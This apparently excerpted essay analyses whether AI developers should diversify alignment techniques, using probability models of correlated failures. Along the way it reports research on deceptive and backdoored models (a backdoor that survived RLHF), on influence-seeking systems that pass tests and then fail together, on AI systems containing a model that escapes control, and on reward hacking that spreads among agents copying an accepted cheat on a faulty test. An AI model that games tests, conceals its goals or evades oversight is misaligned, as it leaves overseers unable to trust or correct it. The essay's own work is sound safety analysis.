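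The three cheap techniques have nearly the same weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows, so on this analysis, adding one to the other does not protect a developer against any new condition. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because bad generalization is the only weakness they share.

An unreliable technique can therefore still be worth adding. Suppose a developer's first layer fails 10% of the time. If a second layer fails 5% of the time, but only when the first one also fails, the joint failure rate is 5%. An independent layer that fails 30% of the time would reduce the joint failure rate to 3%.

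Although one layer can catch failures that another misses, a layer with a low safety tax can't make up for a layer with a high one, because the developer bears both.

The table rests on judgment, not experiments, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory. Their text also contradicts it in places. For example, the text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as prone to neither. A "yes" in the table could mean a 2% or a 90% chance of failure. Dung and Mai do cite some experimental evidence that standard techniques can fail together. In a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, a model kept a backdoor (a planted tendency to misbehave when its prompt contained a certain trigger) despite RLHF, fine-tuning on good behaviour and training on adversarial examples.

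The techniques with the most distinctive weaknesses are also the hardest to combine. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering all work with a model that has already learned most of its abilities from text. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI requires a new kind of system. If one developer can't combine all these techniques, different developers could each use a different one, but that would change what it takes for the overall defence to fail.

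### One failure or five

Safety layers within a system protect well because any one of them is supposed to be enough to stop a failure. Systems from different developers act separately, so a sound system at one company does not automatically stop a dangerous one at another.

Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system. The number is invented, but it shows how correlation matters. If the failures are independent,

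P(at least one fails) = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

P(all five fail) = 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

If the failures are perfectly correlated, both probabilities are 0.1. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would average the probabilities, getting 0.255 for at least one failure and 0.05 for five. The table also includes the cases in between.

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Independent | Perfectly correlated | Even chance of either |
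|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 10% | 25.5% |
| Two | 8.1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Three | 0.9% | 10% | 5.4% |
| Four | 0.05% | 10% | 5.0% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% | 5.0% |

Correlation lowers the risk if one failure is enough for a catastrophe, and raises it if one sound system could contain the rest. The average number of failures is 0.5 in every column, so correlation only changes how they are grouped. If a catastrophe requires at least two failures, independence is slightly safer in this example, but a higher failure rate can reverse this. If each system had a 50% chance of failing, at least two would fail 81% of the time under independence, compared with 50% under perfect correlation.

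In *the case for mixed deployment*, Cleo considers a similar choice within one organisation, between running many copies of its most trusted AI model and running a mixture of models. If the organisation runs copies of one model, probably either all of them are plotting against it or none are. A mixture makes it more likely that at least one model is plotting, but also that at least one is not.

In Cleo's model, the chance of catastrophe is sᵑ, where s is the share of models that are plotting and η determines how the danger grows with that share. If η is 1, the danger is proportional to s, and the risk from the five developers is 10% whether or not their failures are correlated. If η is 5, a minority of plotting models poses little danger, and the risk is 0.16% if failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. If η is 0.5, even one plotting model poses a lot of danger,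 and the risk is 20% if failures are independent, double the 10% under perfect correlation.

Cleo thinks the danger probably grows slowly at first, mainly because one honest model could expose the others' signals, backdoors or hidden abilities. The strongest counterarguments are that one bad model might steal secrets, sabotage research or blackmail someone. These are guesses about systems that don't exist yet, and the answer may differ by type of harm. A single system that helped release a deadly virus could cause a catastrophe whatever the other four did, whereas a system that slowly corrupted a company's accounts would give the others time to notice.

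The other AIs must also be powerful enough to contain one that goes out of control. The undated blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* describes a toy model in which they try to shut it down. If they can't combine their efforts, only the most capable AI can escape, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance that this AI goes out of control. For the five developers, that would be 10% whether or not their failures were correlated.

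If the AIs can work together, having more of them usually helps, unless one is far ahead. In the post's simulations, having 200 AIs kept the risk at or below about 1% when their abilities were fairly close, but risks above 10% remained quite likely when their abilities were widely spread. The simulation settings were guesses, but the general point is sound. A developer whose system is safe but much weaker than the others may not be able to contain them.

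### When sharing a technique is worth the risk

The comparison so far assumes that every technique is equally reliable, but developers who share a technique may be able to improve it. Researchers who find a flaw in one company's model can look for it in the others, and methods for studying a model's internal workings are much more useful if most companies use the same basic design. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that one hiring algorithm is easier to check than 90.

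How reliable a shared technique must be depends on how many systems have to fail to cause a catastrophe. If five developers' independent techniques would each fail 10% of the time and one failure is enough, a shared technique is safer as long as it fails less than 41% of the time, about four times the rate of the techniques it replaced. If all five systems have to fail, the shared technique is safer only if it fails less than once in 100,000 times, which nobody could credibly promise.

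Most people will be unsure which case applies. If w is the probability that one failure is enough, and all five are needed otherwise, the risk is about 0.41w with independent techniques and 0.1 with a shared one. Sharing is then safer if w is above about 24%, or above about 12% if sharing also halves the failure rate to 5%. So even someone who thinks a sound system could probably contain the others might prefer a shared technique.

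These thresholds assume that developers using different techniques would fail independently, which is unlikely. Models from different companies already share many errors, and post-training appears to make their judgments more alike. If developers would often fail together even with different techniques, varying the techniques adds less danger in the first case and less protection in the second.

### How alike competing systems would be

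Some alignment researchers expect advanced AI systems to be very similar, mainly because of cost. Training a system costs far more than running a copy, so most organisations will use an existing one instead of training their own. A competitor that trains its own has good reason to copy a method that worked, since a failed attempt could waste an enormous sum. Developers also use their current models to help build the next ones, which could pass on flaws. If these researchers are right, nearly all advanced systems will be aligned or nearly all misaligned, and the alignment of the first one matters a great deal.

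Rival designs have often converged in other fields. The fighter planes of the Second World War differed in ways that mattered to their pilots, but nearly all were metal monoplanes with a propeller. By contrast, Manhattan Project scientists developed two types of atomic bomb at the same time because they weren't sure which would work better. Developers who don't know how to align an advanced system might diversify for the same reason, and commercial secrecy also makes it harder for them to copy each other.

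A more basic objection is that similar designs need not lead to similar alignment. Companies can start with much the same architecture and training text, then fine-tune their models for different purposes with different data. Different fine-tuning might produce different dangerous tendencies, but it might also leave in place one that every model picked up earlier in training.

### Systems that might all fail at once

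In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how AI systems might behave well for years and then fail together. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence for its own ends could perform as well as one with the intended goals, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Tests for good behaviour might not separate the two, since an influence-seeking system would also try to pass them. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thinks this could very plausibly happen by default.

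At first, these systems would mostly make themselves useful. There might be occasional disasters, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But as society came to depend on AI, it would eventually become unable to recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, because they could gain more from the aftermath of a collapse.

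He thinks the collapse would probably begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail under the strain, creating conditions that were absent from other systems' training and causing more of them to fail.

This account gives two separate causes of joint failure. The first is that many systems have the same reason to stop cooperating at the same time. Varied alignment techniques would help with this if some of them produced systems that didn't seek influence. The second is a chain reaction, in which each failure makes the next more likely. A chain reaction could spread between systems that have nothing in common except that they depend on each other, so varied techniques might not stop it.

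One early commenter on Christiano's post suggested that AI-run companies could merge far more easily than human ones, until a single AI controlled a whole economy. Christiano answered that this would make the risk worse but not change its broad outline. Another commenter complained that readers might miss the role of force. For humans to lose control permanently, AI systems would need military power that people could not overcome. If so, one sound AI system could protect people only if it or they could match that power.

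### Whether the first failure would be a warning

Variety might also help by letting developers learn from one another's failures. In the model with five developers, there is a 41% chance that some systems fail while others remain sound if failures are independent. This cannot happen if failures are perfectly correlated, because the systems then either all fail or all remain sound.

But if the failures are independent, one system's failure is no evidence about the others. It might frighten governments and companies into being more careful, which could be valuable, but a developer with an unrelated technique wouldn't learn what to fix. A failure is most informative when other systems have the same flaw and there is still time to correct it. Developers who share a technique could therefore learn a lot from the first of them to deploy a system, provided the flaw shows up quickly.

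The worst case is a shared flaw that stays hidden until everyone depends on the technique. Christiano warns that if people are good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. Sceptics reply that AI systems will be bad at deception before they are good at it, so developers should catch some early attempts. This seems right about small deceptions, but catching them may not help developers detect large ones. A captain who catches sailors stealing food every week might still get no warning of a mutiny, because the crew has good reason to wait until it can win.

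Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if current training produced systems that resisted shutdown, developers could switch to a method less likely to produce such systems. This would provide some of the benefit of variety without deploying several kinds of system at once, though someone would have to pay to develop methods that might never be used.

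### Failures that agents copy from each other

Systems can also become alike after deployment. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among AI agents that can see each other's work. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test. The study included 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

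When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them in the team's record cheated anyway. One likely reason is that the record included code that passed a test no honest solution could pass.

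Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, the overall rate had risen from 11% to 30%, or to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

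In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Copying is worse than the correlation from a shared technique because it makes joint failure more common without reducing the chance that at least one system fails. Suppose the five developers' systems initially fail independently, each with a 10% chance, and that if any fails, each of the others has a 50% chance of copying the failure. Copying leaves the chance of at least one failure at 41% but raises the chance that all five fail from 0.001% to about 3.2%.

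It is unclear how readily a failure would pass between different developers' systems. All the agents in Vaid's networks were copies of one OpenAI model. In the other experiments, every OpenAI model was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If that difference comes from training, a mixture of models might slow the spread. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

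### What carries over from hiring

Peng and Garg's labour market has a fixed number of jobs, but the number of misaligned systems isn't fixed. Anywhere from none to all five of the developers could fail, so the total number of failures matters as well as how they are grouped.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox does not apply to alignment techniques either. It arises because, when two firms hire from the same ranked list, the second can choose only from the candidates the first left, whereas one developer's use of an alignment technique doesn't stop others from using it. If five developers adopt a technique that fails less often than their old ones, the average number of failures falls, even though joint failures may become more common.

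The incentives are different too. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a firm keeps the benefit of finding overlooked talent. But a developer that chooses an unusual alignment technique bears the extra cost, while everyone benefits from the lower chance that all systems fail together. Competition may therefore produce too little variety. For a related reason, Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI and iterated amplification, whose costs would put a private company at risk of falling behind.

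The moral objection to rejecting the same person everywhere concerns who is harmed by errors. It has no close counterpart when AI developers share alignment techniques, because a global catastrophe would harm nearly everyone, whichever system caused it.

The link between shared methods and joint failure also applies to alignment. Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on data about the same people tended to fail the same people, and it would be surprising if systems with the same alignment training had unrelated flaws. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies too, so developers who work separately may still fail together. Five developers could each invent their own technique and all fail because none can judge work beyond human ability. As with Littlewood and Miller's programs, different methods help most when the conditions that defeat one are easy for another.

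Researchers could measure some of this by giving the same safety tests to several developers' models and counting how often all of them fail the same test. That would show how often mild failures coincide, though not whether severe ones would. No test could confirm a figure like one in 100,000 for five joint failures. Confirming it with 99% confidence, by the method engineers use for software, would take about 460,000 trials without a joint failure, and each trial would have to be a separate history of AI development.
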